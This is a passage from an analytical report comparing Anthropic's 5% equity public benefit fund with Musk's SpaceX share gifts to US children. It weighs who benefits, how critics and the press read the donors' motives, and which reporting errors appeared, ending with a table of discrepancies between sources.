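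**The newborn** does best, although even she can't be sure of both shares. Suppose she is a US citizen born in early November 2026. She may not have had an account on 25 November, because a Social Security number often takes a few weeks to arrive. If SpaceX counts only accounts active that day, she will miss the company's share. If it uses a later date, she could get that share in December and Musk's in June 2027. Musk's October promise to every child would cover her in either case.

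She can also get the federal $1,000, about four times the value of both shares. The Anthropic founder's gift might add something, depending on which children it covers. None of this depends on whether AI has affected her family. If her mother were a translator who had just lost her job, the baby would get the same shares as any other, and the family couldn't use them to pay the rent.

**The data labeler** tags text and images so that AI systems can learn from them. Musk's promise covers only American children, so it excludes her, and any children she has would need US Social Security numbers to have Trump Accounts. Anthropic's charter refers to benefiting humanity, and its announcement doesn't limit the Fund to Americans. The company calls the research money "a global fund", though it admits that its plans are "somewhat US-centric". A Kenyan university could propose a project that included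 her, but Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million.

A gift the size of Musk's, $255, would matter much more to a Kenyan data labeler than to most American families. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI through a contractor took home no more than about $2 an hour. At that wage, $255 is more than three weeks' full-time pay.

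## How the press and critics contrasted the pledges

Journalists compared the two announcements from the first day. Some asked whether a fund or a direct gift was the better way to share the wealth from AI. Others thought both were meant to improve the public's opinion of AI companies.

### A fund or direct gifts

The Business Index's *Elon Musk Answers Anthropic’s 20% Equity Pledge With SpaceX Shares* (20 October 2026) asked which model "really shares AI-era wealth" and pointed out that neither giver had shown "all the paperwork yet". The complaint was fair at the time, because Musk hadn't said how the shares would reach children and Anthropic hadn't said who would run the Fund. Both have published more since, but by early December Anthropic still hadn't named a recipient.

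The public radio programme Marketplace featured a different critic of each pledge. Ray Madoff assumed that the SpaceX shares would arrive but doubted that one share would help anybody, while Steven Dean doubted that the Fund would ever have to give anything away. Even if both are right, their objections don't settle which pledge is better, because a small gift that arrives may do less good than a large one that might not.

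Fox Business judged Anthropic by Musk's recommendation and reported that the company had not responded to it. But the report came only about 28 hours after the Fund's announcement, and not answering a rival's post within a day doesn't mean Anthropic rejected his idea. Anthropic was also a week away from filing publicly for its listing, and companies in that position often avoid reporters because securities law restricts publicity before a share sale. The silence is slightly stronger evidence of rejection now that seven weeks have passed.

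Writing in Fortune, Burleigh (2026) looked for a contradiction in Musk's views, noting in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares* that Musk was giving away stock despite questioning whether money will matter in the future. Musk can doubt that money will last and still think children should own shares in case it does, though a share that most children must hold for years would be of little use if it doesn't.

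### Musk's rivalry with Anthropic

The Spanish technology site Xataka treated the gift as a contest. In *Elon Musk duplica su apuesta* ("Elon Musk doubles his bet"), Andrés (2026) used a Spanish saying about people who always want to be the centre of attention, calling Musk the dead man at the funeral and the child at the baptism.

It's a joke, but there is good evidence of rivalry in October. Musk made his pledge within about sixteen hours of Anthropic's announcement. In *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*, an article for the newsletter Popular Information, Crosby and Sims (2026) also suggested that he may have wanted to keep up with a competitor.

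Rivalry explains the November expansion less well, because Anthropic had made no new promise for Musk to answer. Treasury Secretary Bessent had mentioned an Anthropic founder's planned gift to Trump Accounts five days before SpaceX announced its own, but nobody has shown that one led to the other. The extra share comes from SpaceX, and all of its stockholders pay for it, so saying that Musk doubled his bet gives him too much credit.

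### The reputation-management argument

Pillai's 25 October column in Open made the bluntest case against both givers. Pillai wrote that most AI companies are struggling to make a profit, and that companies at that stage don't usually give much away. In Pillai's view, AI companies have to give because they are about to do enormous harm to everyone else. AI could wipe out jobs in entire sectors, and data centres use up resources wherever companies build them. The companies know many people will come to hate them, so they give to soften that hatred. Pillai called this "a form of reputation management" and advised readers to take the gifts without being too thankful.

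The column first appeared in a milder form on 20 October, when Pillai wrote in *AI Philanthropy* that there was "nothing wrong" with such giving and called it a legitimate form of corporate social responsibility, but insisted that only self-interest guided it. The version published five days later keeps the reasoning but leaves out the concession, so it sounds more like an accusation.

Several news organisations made the same connection in passing. Rao's *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child* (2026), written for the news site Semafor, described the pledge as the latest effort by "AI titans" to win over a sceptical public. The Emirati newspaper The National also tied the Fund to public anger in its headline, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

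In November, Reuters' *Elon Musk to gift every U.S. child shares in SpaceX* (2026) described the larger gift as an attempt to build public support for Musk's satellite and AI businesses. Reuters also quoted a more favourable view from Chez Anbu, head of wealth advisory at the Singaporean bank OCBC, who said that the gift "clearly helps broaden public participation in the SpaceX story". Anbu added that giving children a stake creates "a powerful narrative", praise that also describes good publicity.

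### The Californian tax vote

In the Spanish newspaper Público, Crespí Ferrer (2026, *Las grandes fortunas de Silicon Valley proponen parches económicos*) called both pledges economic patches meant to numb social discontent, and noted that they came weeks before Californians voted on a proposal to tax billionaires. The proposal was a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires living in the state, and its supporters expected it to raise about $100 billion. The vote was on 3 November, just over two weeks after the pledges.

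If voters see gifts as a substitute for taxes, a rich person could save money by giving away a little to avoid a large tax bill. It is reasonable to suspect this of philanthropy in general, but the suspicion fits these two pledges poorly. Musk lives in Texas, so the tax would not have applied to him.

Anthropic's co-founders had more at stake. Fortune reported on 26 October that their pledge to give away 80% of their equity could be worth nearly $80 billion, which puts their total equity at about $100 billion. If all seven were Californian residents, the tax would have cost them around $5 billion. They owned roughly a tenth of the company, so giving away the whole $48 billion Fund would also cost them about $5 billion. Doing so to avoid the tax would therefore save them little or nothing, unless they feared a series of such taxes. Dario Amodei had also argued in June for higher taxes to pay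 for a basic income, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use the Fund to prevent taxes.

The midterm elections for Congress were on the same day and mattered more to Musk. Chapman reported that he had become their biggest known donor, spending more than $276 million since July to try to save the Republican majorities. A gift to every child through accounts named after a Republican president could have helped that cause. But there is no direct evidence that he timed the pledge for the election, and he promised the shares for the following year.

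### Evidence that the motive was publicity

The most direct evidence comes from David Sacks, a longtime friend of Musk who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. Crosby and Sims quote a post in which Sacks hoped that every AI company would follow Gwynne Shotwell in giving children "a vested interest in their success", which he wrote "would do much to improve the public's image of AI." So at least one person close to Musk had openly recommended gifts of stock as good publicity, though Musk has not given that as his reason.

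Crosby and Sims also cite the Treasury's remark about donors wanting families to feel a stake in the company, but the remark describes donors in general and predates Musk's pledge.

Public concern about AI might have made both companies want better publicity. On 19 October Chapman reported a new poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

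The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because it asked about the speed of AI and neither gift would slow AI down. Musk and Amodei had also called for a slowdown in September, so they agreed with the majority on this question. A September Quinnipiac University poll, which Crosby and Sims cite, is more relevant. It found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a generous gift might increase that trust.

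Protests over data centres affect both companies. Pillai mentioned protests from Thane in India to Memphis in Tennessee, where Musk's AI company built its first large data centre. According to Fortune, Anthropic's prospectus revealed plans to set up its own data centres, so the company will need the goodwill of people nearby. Reuters reported that opponents of data centres were among the Democrats' biggest winners in the midterms. However, neither gift is aimed at places where the companies want to build.

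Reuters also noted that the November expansion came hours after the Federal Communications Commission let SpaceX deploy a million satellites for data centres in space, a decision that left the American Astronomical Society "disheartened and dismayed". SpaceX already had the approval, so the gift can't have been meant to win it, but it could have drawn attention away from the complaints. The timing may also be a coincidence, since a company's lawyers usually need more than a few hours to prepare an issue of new shares.

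Anthropic's coming listing gave it a reason to care about its image in October. Fortune reported that the company's prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk. This is weak evidence of that concern, because lawyers list every risk they can think of.

The listing also explains the timing, whether or not Anthropic wanted publicity. Investors need to know how many shares a company has to judge what each is worth. If Anthropic had created 847 million more shares for the Fund just after selling stock to the public, the new stockholders would have had good reason to complain. A company that wanted such a fund would therefore do best to set it up and announce it before the sale.

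### Evidence for other motives

Anthropic's giving began well before October, so it would be hard to argue that all of it was a response to the anger that autumn. The company was already matching its employees' donations in 2025, and Dario Amodei wrote about the co-founders' 80% pledge in a January 2026 essay. At the time of the October announcement, that pledge was worth more than the Fund.

Early giving can still help a company's image, and Anthropic used it that way in October, when it added the older pledges to the Fund to reach its figure of roughly 20%.

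Anthropic said it keeps its existing public-benefit work, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, inside the company because that work also has "for-profit value". It said it created the Fund to pursue its mission in new ways. This division is sensible, but it doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, since a good reputation has for-profit value too.

The Fund's design is better evidence. If Anthropic had wanted only good publicity, it could have announced a first gift to a popular cause and named the people it would help. Instead it announced an LLC with no recipients, which drew criticism from Dean and questions from Fox Business. Musk's gift is far easier to publicise, since anyone can understand a share for every child. But Anthropic may simply have misjudged how people would react.

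The history of Musk's pledge also goes back further than the sixteen hours before it. President Trump told CNBC in early July that he thought Musk would give SpaceX stock to the accounts, according to Crosby and Sims. Shotwell and her husband made their own stock pledge a few days later. The Next Web's *SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts* reported that Trump was publicly nudging Musk to follow, while Musk stayed quiet about his plans. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have influenced the timing of Musk's pledge more than his decision to make one. Pleasing the president would be another self-interested motive, but a different one from improving the image of AI.

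The Shotwells' gift shows that people at SpaceX were planning to give shares to children three months before the Fund existed, so rivalry with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The gift is much weaker evidence against a publicity motive, since Sacks was writing about it when he said that such donations would improve AI's image. Its emphasis on Texas could also win goodwill for SpaceX, which is based there, as Hoffman noted, but local loyalty explains that emphasis just as well.

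Treasury rules that opened Trump Accounts to stock took effect less than three weeks before Musk's pledge, which is another possible reason for its timing. But the rules can't fully explain the date, because the Shotwells had been willing to promise shares in July without them.

Crosby and Sims suggested another motive. They wrote that Musk would probably give the shares through his own foundation, which would help it meet its legal minimum for annual giving. Deutscher wrote that the foundation had more than $14 billion in assets and had reportedly missed the minimum for four years. The minimum on that sum is about $700 million a year, a small fraction of the $10 billion Musk promised, so meeting it may be a welcome side effect but is unlikely to be the reason for the gift.

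Both givers very likely cared about their reputations. Pillai's first column claimed that they cared about nothing else, which is much less likely. A selfish donor would probably choose a gift that helps the giver, but so would a generous donor who is happy to get some credit.

### Why the motive doesn't settle the matter

A SpaceX share was worth $127 on 25 November, whether Musk gave it out of kindness or to annoy Anthropic. Likewise, if the Fund paid for retraining and the retraining worked, the workers would have new jobs even if Anthropic had only wanted better headlines. A sincere donor can waste money as easily as a cynical one. People can only find out whether either gift does any good by looking at what arrives and what happens to those who receive it.

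Motive is more useful for predicting what a donor will do next. Someone who wants publicity gets much of it on the day of the announcement and has less reason to follow through later. Deutscher recalled that Musk pledged $1 billion to OpenAI soon after its launch in 2015 but donated only $38 million. But such a donor will also want to avoid the embarrassment of failing to deliver shares to 70 million children.

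A desire for publicity can also affect which gift a donor chooses. A small present for every child makes a better headline than a large one for a few people who badly need it, even if the large one would do more good. The design of Musk's gift therefore deserves close examination, but Madoff's objection to its size doesn't depend on Musk's motives.

Crosby and Sims raised the more serious worry that gifts of stock could sway "an entire generation of children and their parents". They imagined a company that met opposition to a new data centre and responded by giving shares to every child in the area. If the shares persuaded parents to accept a data centre that harmed them, the gift could leave the area worse off.

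Two SpaceX shares seem to be worth too little to have much influence of this kind. If a new regulation cut the company's value by 10%, a child would lose about $25, and few parents would change their vote over that. People sometimes grow more attached to things they own than the value of those things would justify, and Sacks and the Treasury expected families to feel a connection to the company. A much larger gift to one town would be more concerning, but neither Musk nor Anthropic has proposed one.

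### Errors and differences between reports

The most important disagreement is over how much Anthropic promised. The Business Index put a "20% equity pledge" in its headline, but that figure also counts the earlier pledges. EconoTimes and most other outlets gave the correct figure for the Fund, which is 5%.

At the May valuation, the mistake makes Anthropic's promise look about eighteen times as large as Musk's October pledge, instead of four and a half times. Anthropic made the confusion more likely by giving both figures in one announcement.

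Rao and Deutscher both wrote "at least 5%", which is more accurate but still slightly overstates the pledge. Deutscher also wrote that Anthropic intends to add 2% every time its valuation rises by half, but the board only has the option to do so.

Reports valued the November expansion at either $18 billion or $18.5 billion. Andrés used the higher figure, which implies about 72.5 million children at $255 each. The lower figure is close to the value of two shares for each of almost 70 million Trump Accounts.

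Some other slips could mislead a reader who saw only one article.

| Source | What it reported | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deutscher | Anthropic hoped for a $2 billion valuation | It hoped for $2 trillion, the figure that makes 20% worth $400 billion |
| Deutscher | Musk disclosed that he would give "shares directly to the public" | Those words were his advice to Anthropic |
| Chapman | Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with five others | Anthropic has seven co-founders, so there were six others |
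| Crosby and Sims | No child can sell the donated stock for at least five years | Older teenagers can sell sooner, when their account's growth period ends |
| Andrés | Musk's own share will come from a pay bonus that unlocks in June 2027 | Musk's post, which the article reproduces, refers to the end of his lock-up |
| Andrés | The Fund's purpose is to limit AI's effect on jobs | Anthropic gave jobs as one example of what the Fund might address |
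| Reuters | Every American child will get two shares | SpaceX promised its share only to active Trump Accounts, as the same article explains further down |
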